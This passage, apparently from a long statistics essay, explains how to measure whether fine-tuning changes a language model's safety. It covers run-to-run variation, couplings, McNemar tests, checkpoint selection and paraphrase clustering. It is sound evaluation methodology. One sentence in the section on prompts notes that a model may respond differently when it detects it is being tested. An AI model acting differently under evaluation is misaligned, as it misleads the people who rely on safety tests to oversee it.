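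A developer who controls the software can therefore make greedy decoding repeatable, although Mahale warns that a new processor or software version can still change the responses. But greedy decoding produces only one of the responses a model might give, and users of a chatbot that samples its responses will see others too.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), every model but one gave harmful responses to fewer than 1.6% of 313 harmful requests under greedy decoding. Sampling 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1.0 raised the number of requests with at least one harmful response 6- to 60-fold. One Llama model gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but not after 1,000 samples per request. Two models can therefore give equally safe greedy responses to a prompt while one is much more likely to give a user a harmful response.

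### How often does one model change its answer?

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how much safety outcomes vary when the model and the prompt stay the same. The 876 prompts were direct harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with no added text designed to defeat safety training. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed determines the sequence of random numbers the software uses. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

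The table gives the percentage of prompts whose responses received more than one label. Each temperature column covers five responses per prompt, and the last column covers all 20.

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
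| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

The last column, the study's headline result, mixes the effects of chance and temperature, since a model at temperature 0 and the same model at temperature 1.0 are different versions of a treatment. The column for temperature 1.0 is a better measure of chance because only the seed varied. Even in that column, between one prompt in eight and one in four received more than one label.

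A label is also more likely to change when there are three possible labels than when there are only pass and fail. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts received more than one label across their 20 responses. This falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as unsafe, and to 11.4% if it counts as safe.

Some of the label changes come from the judge. Larsen measured this using prompts where all five responses at temperature zero were exactly the same, so any difference in the labels had to be the judge's error. Llama 3.1 gave five identical responses to 643 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels on one of those prompts. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to only 154 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels on nine. So at least 9 of the 81 Qwen 2.5 prompts whose labels changed at temperature zero changed only because of the judge. The true number could be higher, because this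 check cannot detect the judge's errors on responses that differ even slightly. Larsen could not run the check for the other two models.

A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labeled the responses of two of the models. Counting only the responses on which both judges agreed reduced the share of prompts that changed label from 26.8% to 17.5%. The drop doesn't isolate judge error either, because the judges are most likely to disagree about borderline responses, and those may be where the model really varies.

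The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By this measure, 89% of 112 prompts about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of 15 about self-harm. A single run is therefore reasonably reliable for some prompts but very unreliable for others.

Larsen leaves open whether larger models are steadier, and the evidence on this is less direct. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on programming problems, and these models also gave mixed results on about 20% of the problems. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that prompts that had seemed safe after a few runs often failed intermittently when repeated. Models with similar scores after a few runs could have very different failure rates over many. Its companion,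 *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), notes that a single run can only give an estimated failure rate of 0 or 1.

This variation makes a single pair of runs hard to interpret. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical tester who compares two models without knowing they are identical copies. The copies would still give different outcomes on some prompts. So if the base model gives a safe response and the tuned model an unsafe one, the fine-tune may have made an unsafe response to that prompt more likely, or it may have had no effect.

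### The effect on a run and the effect on a prompt

Horta Ribeiro distinguishes between a problem and a run in his example of a model solving math problems. For a safety test, let i stand for a prompt and r for one run on that prompt. Each run has two potential outcomes, and

effect on run r of prompt i = Yᵢᵣ(1) − Yᵢᵣ(0)

The effect on a single run is −1, 0 or 1, and nobody ever observes it, because each run uses only one model. Running the other model on the same prompt produces a different run, just as the man's second headache was a different headache from his first.

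The effect on the prompt is an average over runs. Write pᵢ(0) for the probability that the base model responds safely to prompt i and pᵢ(1) for the tuned model's probability. Then

effect on prompt i = pᵢ(1) − pᵢ(0)

A developer can estimate the effect on one prompt the way a randomized trial estimates an average effect. The runs take the place of the patients, and the prompt is the population they come from. Horta Ribeiro contrasts this with a vaccine trial whose outcome is death, where each person can contribute only one outcome.

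Suppose a prompt has a 90% probability of a safe response under the base model and 96% under the tuned model. The effect on the prompt is 6 percentage points. With 1,000 independent runs of each model, the developer would expect about 900 and 960 safe responses, and the estimated effect would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points.

The developer doesn't need to sample responses if a model can reply only with one of two tokens, such as "yes" or "no". The developer can then read the probability of each token directly from the model, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues mention. For ordinary responses, there are far too many possible texts to add up their probabilities.

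Defining improved and worsened prompts by these probabilities solves the problem that Gelman and Mikhaeil illustrated with Russian roulette, because a prompt no longer counts as worsened only by chance.

### Three versions of the sharp null

When responses are random, "no effect on any prompt" can mean three different things.

| Hypothesis | What it requires for every prompt |
|---|---|
| Same-response null | Given the same random numbers, both models produce the same response |
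| Same-distribution null | Every possible response has the same probability under both models |
| Same-probability null | A safe response has the same probability under both models |

The same-response null implies the same-distribution null, because two models that give the same response for every set of random numbers must produce each response equally often. The same-distribution null implies the same-probability null, because the probability of a safe response is the sum of the probabilities of the responses the judge would accept. The same-probability null implies the average null.

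These implications do not work in reverse. Suppose both models refuse a request 90% of the time, but the base model refuses curtly and the tuned model refuses kindly. The same-probability null can then be true even though the same-distribution null is false.

Now suppose both models answer "yes" or "no" to a prompt with probability one half each. The base model's software outputs "yes" when the random number is below 0.5, and the tuned model's software outputs "yes" when it is above 0.5. The two distributions are identical, but the models disagree on every run in which they share a random number. This requires two different sampling methods. If both models use the same method and the same list of tokens, equal distributions mean equal probabilities at every step, so the same random numbers select the same tokens, and the same-response and same-distribution nulls are equivalent.

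Both null hypotheses are almost certainly false after any fine-tune. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 continue sentences from Wikipedia. They then generated text from a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, using random numbers consistent with the original model's output. In one sentence, an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player. They also edited a different model to place the Louvre in Rome, and even this narrow edit changed roughly 10 to 15% of the text in unrelated sentences.

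Such changes have little to do with safety, so rejecting these two hypotheses doesn't help a developer. The relevant null is the same-probability null, and a single changed outcome cannot refute it. If both models respond safely with probability 0.90 and the runs are independent, one will respond safely and the other unsafely 18% of the time. The developer needs repeated runs and a statistical test to tell whether the probabilities differ.

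Gelman's objection to the sharp null still applies, because a change in probability from 0.9000 to 0.9001 would make the same-probability null false. The size of the effect on a prompt is more informative than whether it is exactly zero.

### Would the other model have given a safe response?

Suppose the base model gave a user an unsafe response to the prompt whose probability of a safe response rose from 0.90 to 0.96 after fine-tuning. The developer may want to know whether the tuned model would have responded safely. That depends on the effect of fine-tuning on that particular run, which the developer cannot determine from the two probabilities.

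To answer it, the developer needs a *coupling*, a rule for pairing the possible runs of one model with those of the other. The table shows three couplings for this prompt.

| Base model → tuned model | Most agreement | Independent runs | Least agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe → safe | 0.90 | 0.864 | 0.86 |
| Unsafe → safe | 0.06 | 0.096 | 0.10 |
| Safe → unsafe | 0 | 0.036 | 0.04 |
| Unsafe → unsafe | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0 |

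The chance that a run turns from safe to unsafe can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.04. These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits again, applied to the runs of one prompt instead of the prompts in a test. If the two models' runs are independent, the chance is 0.90 × 0.04, or 0.036.

The user's response is among the 10% of base model runs that are unsafe. If the two models' outcomes agree as often as possible, the tuned model would have been safe in 6 of those 10 percentage points, so the chance that it would have prevented the harm is 60%. The chance is 96% if the outcomes are independent and 100% if they agree as rarely as possible.

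A simple program can produce either extreme. Suppose it draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each run, and the base model responds safely if the number is below 0.90. If the tuned model responds safely when the number is below 0.96, no run turns from safe to unsafe. If it instead responds safely when the number is above 0.04, every run with a number below 0.04 turns from safe to unsafe. The tuned model is safe 96% of the time under both rules, so users could never tell which rule it follows.

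This problem is deeper than the one in medicine. Neyman did not know how two varieties' yields on the same plot were correlated, but he could suppose that a true correlation existed. For a language model, the correlation between paired runs depends on how someone wrote the sampling software. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two causal models can predict the same results for every possible experiment and still differ on what would have happened in a particular case.

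### Shared seeds and the Gumbel-max method

The obvious way to pair runs is to give both models the same seed. The pairing also depends on how the software turns the random numbers into tokens, which it can do in several ways.

One common method divides the range from 0 to 1 into stretches, one for each token and as long as its probability, and picks the token whose stretch contains the random number. Suppose the base model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and the tuned model gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. B's probability is the same in both models, but its stretch moves from 0.1–0.5 to 0.2–0.6 because A's is longer in the tuned model. The two models pick the same token for 80% of random numbers. If the software lists the tokens in the order B, A, C, they pick the same token for 90%, with the same probabilities as before.

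The loss of agreement can be much larger when the vocabulary has many tokens. Mahale simulated pairs of artificial distributions whose samples could have agreed 82% of the time under the best possible coupling. Sharing a random number in this way gave 41% agreement in one test with 32 tokens, and less than 1% in some cases with up to 100,000 tokens, which is closer to a real vocabulary. The simulations did not use a language model, and the figures varied greatly with the shape of the distributions.

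The *Gumbel-max* method keeps the choices closer together. At each step, the software draws a separate random number for every token from a bell-like but lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution. It adds each number to the logarithm of that token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the token t with the largest log(probability of t) + Uₜ

Each token then wins with exactly its own probability. To compare two models, the software uses the same numbers Uₜ for both.

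Suppose the model can give only two replies, one safe and one unsafe, each a single token. Under the base model, the safe reply is nine times as probable, so the unsafe reply is chosen only if its random number exceeds the safe reply's by more than log 9, or about 2.2. Under the tuned model, the safe reply is 24 times as probable, so the difference must exceed log 24, or about 3.2. A difference of 2.5 gives an unsafe reply from the base model and a safe one from the tuned model. No difference changes a run from safe to unsafe. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove this for two single-token replies and any sampling method with a property called counterfactual stability.

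The Gumbel-max method has this property, which Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* with two tokens, A and B. Suppose their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and the software picks A. If the probabilities had been 0.7 and 0.3, it would still have picked A, because A would have been relatively more likely.

The guarantee covers the choice of one token, not the safety of a whole response. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve and generated the rest with the same random numbers. The new story followed the old one at first, then diverged. Lyra ended up alone and regretful, while Maeve was reunited with her lost love. Similarly, a tuned model that is more likely to respond safely could still respond unsafely on a few runs where the original model responded safely,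 because one different token early on can lead to a completely different response.

Even for a single token, the method's answer depends on a convention. Ravfogel and colleagues defend using it partly as an "appeal to precedent", since researchers have long modeled human choices in a similar way. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual stability may not suit every application. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the method always raises the probability of the token that actually occurred, which biases it toward the original response.

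*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a case with three possible outcomes, one of which occurred. This observation gives no information about which of the other two was more likely, but the Gumbel-max method changes their relative chances anyway. The paper instead calculates the range of answers that different conventions allow. For the user who received an unsafe response, the range is 60% to 100%.

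A developer who quotes a single figure from that range should also name the coupling behind it.

### What the choice of coupling changes

The effect on the prompt is the same under every coupling. In each column of the table above, the chance that the response turns from unsafe to safe is 0.06 higher than the chance that it turns from safe to unsafe. Corvelo Benz and colleagues stress that sharing random numbers changes only how the two models' responses are paired, not how likely each model is to give a particular response.

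Sharing them can still reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the effect. If both models tend to be safe on the same runs, some of the chance variation cancels in the difference. For the prompt in the example, the variance of the difference between two paired runs is 0.128 if the runs are independent and 0.056 if they agree as often as possible. With that much agreement, the developer would need fewer than half as many runs for the same precision.

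Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions with models from the Llama family. Sharing random numbers reduced the number of samples needed by 40% in one subject for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and by up to 75% for more similar models. They expect the method to work well for fine-tuned versions of one model. The reduction would probably be smaller for long safety responses, which have more opportunities to diverge, and it disappears when the models are very different.

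Wang calls fixing the seed brittle because it removes the randomness only when the model is exactly the same. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that a seed controls the random choice of tokens but not the rounding differences caused by changes in batch size.

Counts of wins and losses do depend on the coupling. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared six Llama models on 500 questions from real users, using another model to judge which response was better. With independent runs, an 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed version of it tied for first place. With shared random numbers, the uncompressed model alone came first. A developer who reports how many prompts did better or worse with the tuned model therefore needs to say how the runs were coupled. With independent runs, the response to the example prompt would go from safe to unsafe in 3.6% of pairs, even though fine-tuning made an unsafe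 response less likely.

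## What does a paired test on shared prompts test?

When both models answer the same 1,000 prompts once each, the tester can sort the prompts by their pair of outcomes. Suppose the running example's shared design gives these counts.

| | Tuned model safe | Tuned model unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model safe | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Base model unsafe | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

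The totals are 90% and 94%, as in the split design, which would have shown only those totals. The paired design also shows that 60 prompts went from an unsafe response to a safe one and 20 went the other way. A paired test compares these two numbers, and here it gives strong evidence that the tuned model is safer on average. It does not show that the fine-tune made responses to any of the 20 prompts less safe, because a response can also change from safe to unsafe by chance.

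### The sign test and McNemar's test

A *discordant pair* is a prompt on which the two runs have different outcomes, and the table has 80 of them. If changing the model makes no difference, a discordant pair is equally likely to go from unsafe to safe or from safe to unsafe. The *sign test* treats the 80 pairs as 80 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of 60 or more heads is about 4 in a million, or 9 in a million counting 60 or more tails as well.

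The statistician Quinn McNemar published a version for large samples in 1947:

z = (unsafe to safe − safe to unsafe)/√(unsafe to safe + safe to unsafe)

For the table above, this is 40/√80, or about 4.5. The split design gave a z of only 3.3 from the same percentages.

The choice of version matters when few outcomes change. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe airway tests on 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed a breathing problem and one lost it. McNemar's formula gives a p-value of 0.034, and the exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.070. In cases with 10 to 100 pairs and no real difference, the exact test falsely rejected the null hypothesis about 2% of the time on average instead of the intended 5%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability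 of the observed result and gives 0.039 for the children. A developer testing a small category of prompts could easily face the same choice, but with 60 changes against 20, all the versions lead to the same conclusion.

The 920 prompts with matching outcomes don't affect the result. For this reason, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend dropping prompts that are unlikely to change. They ran a model ten times on 12,032 exam questions and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Without those questions, a test of a compressed version of the model would still have included 1,662 of the 1,864 changed outcomes. This is efficient if the only aim is to detect a change in the average. It seems risky for safety, because the other 202 changes were on questions where the original model had been completely consistent, and a developer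 would particularly want to know if the model had become unsafe on a prompt where it used to be reliably safe.

The test also detects only an imbalance between the two directions of change. If 50 prompts go from unsafe to safe and 50 go from safe to unsafe, z is zero, although 100 outcomes differ. Kübler and colleagues found nearly this balance when they compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that stores its numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. Of 25,282 questions, the compressed version got 1,095 wrong that the original got right, and 1,106 right that the original got wrong. The p-value for a loss of accuracy was 0.60.

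Rerunning the original model with the same command changed 331 outcomes, 163 for the worse and 168 for the better. Kübler and colleagues argue against judging a model by its number of changed outcomes, because harmless rounding errors also change some. That is sensible if only average accuracy matters, but someone who depends on particular answers would want to know about 2,201 changes, which is far more than 331.

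### What takes the place of random assignment?

In the split design, the p-value is based on the random assignment of prompts to models. In the shared design, both models get every prompt, so the test needs another justification for assuming that, under the null hypothesis, each discordant pair is equally likely to favor either model.

The closest randomized experiment is the matched-pair design, which Ding analyzes. An experimenter sorts patients into pairs of similar people and flips a coin in each pair to decide who gets the treatment. Suppose the sharp null is true, so that each patient's outcome is the same either way. The coin then matters only in discordant pairs, where one patient would recover and the other would not, and it decides whether that recovery counts for or against the treatment. The number of discordant pairs is the same however the coins land, and the number favoring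 the treatment follows the coin-toss distribution exactly. Fisher applied this design's randomization test to Charles Darwin's measurements of cross-fertilized and self-fertilized corn.

For the average null, Ding shows that Neyman's method gives nearly the same statistic in a large experiment:

z = (unsafe to safe − safe to unsafe)/√[unsafe to safe + safe to unsafe − (difference between them)²/N]

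where N is the number of pairs. With the counts in the table, this is 4.52 instead of 4.47. As in the split design, Neyman's test rejects slightly more readily when there is a real average effect. With pass/fail outcomes, a cleverer statistic would not help here either when 50 changes in each direction cancel.

Two runs on the same prompt resemble two patients in a matched pair, but the runs aren't randomly assigned to treatment and control. Chance can enter in two other ways.

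One is the random sampling of runs. Take a fixed prompt and let p(0) and p(1) be its probabilities of a safe response under the base and tuned models. If the runs are independent,

chance of unsafe to safe = [1 − p(0)] × p(1)

chance of safe to unsafe = p(0) × [1 − p(1)]

The first chance minus the second is p(1) − p(0), the effect on the prompt. If the two probabilities are equal, so are the two chances, and a discordant pair on that prompt is like a fair coin toss, whether the shared probability is 0.5 or 0.99. Under the same-probability null, the fine-tune leaves every prompt's probability of a safe response unchanged, so the sign test is exact no matter how much the prompts differ from each other.

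Now suppose that the effects on these fixed prompts only balance on average. The difference between the two counts then has the variance

Σ [chance of unsafe to safe + chance of safe to unsafe − (effect on the prompt)²]

McNemar's test estimates the first two terms from the number of discordant pairs and leaves out the last one, which Wang includes in his formula for the noise from repeated runs. In a large test, it therefore overestimates the chance variation and is cautious, for much the same reason that Neyman's standard error is. For example, suppose 50 prompts go from always unsafe to always safe, 50 do the reverse, and the rest are always safe. The difference between the two counts of discordant pairs is zero in every run, but the test's estimate of its standard deviation is 10.

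The other source of chance is the choice of prompts. Kübler and colleagues, like Miller, treat the prompts as independent draws from a population. The average effect in that population is zero exactly when the two kinds of discordant pair are equally likely, so the sign test is exact for the average null, no matter how much the effects vary between prompts. This assumes that the developer collected the prompts independently, and a set containing several paraphrases of one request would violate that assumption.

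| Source of chance | Hypothesis for which the sign test is exact |
|---|---|
| A coin flip within each matched pair | No unit's outcome depends on the treatment |
| Independent runs on fixed prompts | Every prompt has the same probability of a safe response under both models |
| Prompts drawn independently from a population | The average effect in the population is zero |

A tester can report a McNemar p-value without saying which of these two hypotheses it tests, since the arithmetic is the same for both. Fagerland and colleagues note that letting the probabilities differ from subject to subject may be more realistic. The standard statistic for that case is the square of McNemar's statistic, and they choose not to specify which of the two hypotheses they are testing.

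Safety researchers often use both sources of chance. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning turned on and off, using about 1,635 shared prompts. By one measure, unsafe output was 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points more common with reasoning on, depending on model size. The exact McNemar p-values were all below one in ten million. The confidence intervals came from a *bootstrap*, which simulates a new set of prompts by drawing at random from the existing pairs, with repeats allowed.

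The distinction matters when a test has many runs but few prompts. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), each model answered each of ten prompts at least 240 times. The analysis treats these runs as independent observations when comparing two models on one prompt. For comparisons over all the prompts, it uses only the ten per-prompt differences in rates, because 2,460 runs on ten prompts provide little evidence about how the models would differ on another prompt.

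### Several explanations of one table

The table of 1,000 prompts would be expected if the fine-tune improved 60 prompts and worsened 20, but also if it worsened none, or 400. The columns below show how many prompts have each pair of probabilities.

| Probability of a safe response, base → tuned | 20 worsened | None worsened | 400 worsened slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 880 | 860 | 500 |
| 0 → 1 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
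| 1 → 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 1 → 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| 0 → 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 |

In the middle column, 80 prompts are safe half the time under both models. With one independent run from each model, about 20 of them will be safe under both, 20 will be unsafe under both, 20 will go from unsafe to safe, and 20 will go from safe to unsafe. Including the 40 prompts that really improved, 60 go from unsafe to safe. Including the 860 that are always safe, 880 are safe under both models, and including the 20 that are always unsafe, 40 are unsafe under both.

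In the right-hand column, each of 400 prompts that used to get a safe response every time now has a 5% chance of getting an unsafe one, so about 20 of them will get an unsafe response on a single run.

These explanations call for different actions from the developer. If 20 prompts went from always safe to always unsafe, reading those 20 responses is a good way to find out what went wrong. If none worsened, the same 20 responses are bad luck on prompts that the fine-tune did not affect, and about a third of the apparent improvements are good luck. If 400 worsened slightly, the 20 are a small sample of a much wider problem.

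One run per prompt isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. As in the split design, reversing the test to look for worsened prompts doesn't help. Here the reversed sign test has a p-value of almost 1.

More losses would not necessarily show that fine-tuning made a safe response less likely on any prompt. Suppose 40 prompts went from always unsafe to always safe, and each of the other 960 gets a safe response with probability 0.9375 under both models. The safety rates are again 90% and 94%, and about 56 prompts would go from safe to unsafe by chance.

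Chance can explain only so many changes from safe to unsafe, though. If the runs are independent and a prompt has not worsened, its chance of going from safe to unsafe is at most one quarter, reached when both models are safe half the time. This maximum is lower for prompts that improved. If no prompt worsened, the expected share of prompts that go from safe to unsafe is therefore at most (1 − average effect)/4.

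*Safety Game* (2025), which proposes a way to make a model's answers safer without retraining it, reports a result just beyond this limit. On about 11,435 questions from a safety benchmark, the method answered 4,270 correctly that one baseline method got wrong, and missed 2,543 that the baseline got right. The average gain is 15 points, so chance alone could account for losses on at most about 21% of the questions. The actual figure is 22%, which is nearly four standard errors too high. So the method very probably made the answers to some questions worse, even though the p-value for the average gain was below 0.0001. Few safety tests will have enough changed outcomes for this argument to work.

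Medicine has the same problem. In Senn (2004), *Individual response to treatment*, 1,000 men with erectile dysfunction try a new treatment once, and it succeeds for 700. The treatment could work 70% of the time for every patient, or it could equally work always for 70% of patients and never for the rest, which is what people tend to conclude. In his slides *Response quality and variation*, Senn (2017) writes "You cannot separate headaches and patients" about a migraine trial that treated each patient once.

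The solution is to give each patient each treatment more than once. *Response heterogeneity*, a review of research on psychiatry and chronic pain, explains that such trials are rare because they can be too long, too expensive or unethical. They also require one treatment to wear off before the next begins, which may not happen with psychotherapy. A developer can avoid these problems by running the same prompt several times on each version of the model.

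### More precision about the average

The main benefit of pairing is a more precise estimate of the average effect. If the same prompts tend to be hard for both models, an unusually hard set of prompts lowers both scores, and much of this error cancels in the difference. In Miller's formula, the variance of the estimated difference is

[variance of base outcomes + variance of tuned outcomes − 2 × covariance]/n

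where n is the number of shared prompts and the covariance measures how strongly the two outcomes go together. In the running example, their correlation is about 0.48. Pairing reduces the standard error from 1.21 to 0.89 points, and the 95% interval narrows from 1.6–6.4 points to 2.3–5.7. With separate sets of prompts, the developer would need about 1,870 prompts per model to do as well.

In Miller's example, two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. He puts the reduction in variance at one third, but his formula gives one half.

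Wang divides the remaining noise into two parts. *Data noise* comes from the choice of prompts, and *prediction noise* comes from the random sampling of responses. For the difference between two models answering independently,

total variance = variance of the effects on prompts + average over prompts of [p(0)(1 − p(0)) + p(1)(1 − p(1))]

The first term is data noise and the second is prediction noise. The three explanations of the table divide the same total differently.

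| | 20 worsened | None worsened | 400 worsened slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data noise | 0.0784 | 0.0384 | 0.0594 |
| Prediction noise | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.0190 |
| Total variance | 0.0784 | 0.0784 | 0.0784 |

With one run per prompt, the tester can estimate only the total, not how much the effects vary. The total is enough to compute a confidence interval for the average effect in a population of prompts, so the interval is the same for all three.

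Running each prompt many times and averaging the outcomes removes most of the prediction noise. Wang calculates how much this helps for a typical pair of models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

| Analysis | Standard error, in points | Smallest significant difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 | 8 |
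| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Averaging helps so much here because most of the noise comes from the runs. Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeded data noise across many benchmarks at ordinary temperatures. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on 500 software tasks, the standard error from data noise was only about a sixth of that from prediction noise. This makes it more plausible that chance explains many of the changed outcomes after a fine-tune. But Wang measured only whether answers were correct, and a safety fine-tune may have much more uneven effects because it is meant to change the responses to some prompts and not others.

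Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging. In Miller's example, a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions of a true/false test. At temperature zero, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every one below it becomes 0. This removes the prediction noise but triples the variance between questions.

A more precise estimate of the average can make a result sound more reassuring than it is. Wang imagines one model with a 10% chance of answering each question correctly and another that always answers half the questions correctly and never the other half. The second model averages 50% against the first's 10%, and a paired test with enough questions would leave no doubt that it is better on average, even though it is worse on half the questions.

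A pair also needs two usable outcomes, so pairing can change which prompts the average describes. *Scam2Prompt* (2025), an audit of whether models output scam website addresses, uses McNemar's test to rank models by safety. One of its analyses excludes every prompt that any model's content filter blocked, leaving 637 of 1,377. A model that ranks higher on those 637 is safer on average for prompts that pass all the filters, but it may still be less safe on some of them.

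The number of paired tests grows quickly as more models are compared. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. At least one test found a false difference in 19% of the simulations. In the same paper's comparison of six real models on 1,497 exam questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly at the 0.05 level, but only three did after correcting for the number of tests.

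Mandujano Reyes extends Miller's paired analysis to any number of models by splitting each score into the question's difficulty, the model's overall ability, and a residual that he treats as noise. If a fine-tune makes responses to one prompt safer and responses to another less safe, the residual includes the differences between those effects and the average effect. With one run from each model, these differences can't be separated from the randomness of the responses.

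## When does a prompt stop being a fixed, independent unit?

The tests so far treat the prompts either as a fixed list or as independent draws from a wider population. Neither description is right if the developer used the prompts to train or choose the model, if many of them reword the same request, or if users write them in reply to the model's last response. A model may also respond to a prompt differently when it detects that the prompt is part of a test.

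### Prompts that the developer has already used

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 prompts in the shared design were also in the training data. The tuned model has learned to respond safely to all 400. The fine-tune had no effect on the other 600, and both models are safe on 90% of those. The tuned model's score is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 90%, or 94%, the same as in the running example. The four-point gain is real for these 1,000 prompts, so both the average null and the sharp null are false for them. But the effect is zero on prompts outside the training data, and more runs on the same 1,000 prompts would not reveal this. Removing exact copies from the training data may not be enough, because a model can also learn the right response to a prompt from a close paraphrase.

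A similar problem arises when the developer uses the prompts only to choose between models. Developers save copies of a model during training, called *checkpoints*, and may release the one with the highest safety score. Suppose the fine-tune does nothing, so that the base model and every checkpoint are safe on 90% of the prompts in the population. Each of them answers the same 1,000 prompts once, and the outcomes of any two have a correlation of 0.5. A checkpoint chosen in advance would on average score the same as the base model. The checkpoint with the highest score will usually be ahead:

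expected lead of the best checkpoint = c × σ × √(1 − r)

Here σ is the standard error of one model's score (0.95 points), r is the correlation, k is the number of checkpoints, and c is the expected value of the highest of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten checkpoints, c is about 1.54, so the expected lead is about one point. The table's last column gives the chance that the best checkpoint is significantly safer than the base model in a one-sided test at the 0.05 level.

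| Checkpoints compared | Expected lead of the best, in points | Chance of a false "significant" gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 17% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 20 | 1.3 | 34% |

Checkpoints from the same training run usually resemble each other more than they resemble the base model, so the problem is smaller than in the table but still present.

Rerunning the winning checkpoint removes the part of its lead that comes from lucky runs. The rest comes from which prompts happen to be in the set, and disappears only on new prompts. Wang makes a related criticism of the *training curve*, a plot of a model's score as training proceeds. Every point uses the same questions, so the curve's fluctuations reflect the randomness of the responses but not the choice of questions. He accepts the method when the randomness of the responses is the larger source of error.

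In one of Wang's comparisons of two training runs, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised z from 1.7 to 3.5. Averaging also avoids picking a lucky checkpoint, but the result describes the average of the five checkpoints, not the one the developer releases.

The base model's responses can also influence which prompts get into the test. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts with fixed outcomes, and each model is safe on 9,000 of them. The fine-tune improved 500 prompts and worsened 500, so the average effect is zero. If the developer builds a test from the 1,000 prompts on which the base model failed, the score rises from 0% to 50%. No prompt in this test could have worsened, because the base model was already unsafe on all of them. Real tests built from hard cases, like OpenAI's, are less extreme, but they probably overstate the gain on prompts in general and are poorly suited to finding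 prompts that the fine-tune worsened.

The remedy is to choose some prompts without looking at either model's responses, and to keep them out of training and checkpoint selection. The developer then tests the final model on them once. If the developer looks at the result, changes the model and tests again, the prompts have become part of the selection process.

A developer with no such set can at least correct the p-value. With ten checkpoints, requiring a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05 keeps the chance of a false rejection to 5% or less, but the estimated gain will still be too high.

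### Paraphrases of one request

A developer can turn 200 requests into 1,000 prompts by wording each request in five ways. If the fine-tune makes the response to one wording safer, it probably does the same for the other four, so five improved prompts may provide little more evidence than one.

In the extreme case, all five wordings of a request always have the same pair of outcomes. In the paired table from the previous section, 60 prompts went from unsafe to safe and 20 went the other way. The 60 would then be five wordings each of 12 requests, and the 20 would be five wordings each of 4 requests. The two-sided p-value from the sign test was 9 in a million for the 80 prompts, but it is 0.08 for the 16 requests.

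Usually the wordings of a request are similar but not identical in their outcomes, and the tester needs a *clustered standard error*, a correction that Miller applied to language model tests and that Wang calls impactful. Let dᵢ be the tuned model's outcome on prompt i minus the base model's, and let d̄ be the average of these differences over all n prompts. Then

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ over requests [ Σ over wordings of the request (dᵢ − d̄) ]² )

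The clustered formula adds up the deviations within each request before squaring them. If all five wordings of a request improved and d̄ is 0.04, each deviation is 0.96, so the formula gives 4.8², or 23.0. The ordinary formula squares each deviation first and gets 5 × 0.96², or 4.6, a fifth as much. If one wording improved and another worsened, their deviations nearly cancel, and the clustered formula gives a smaller value than the ordinary one.

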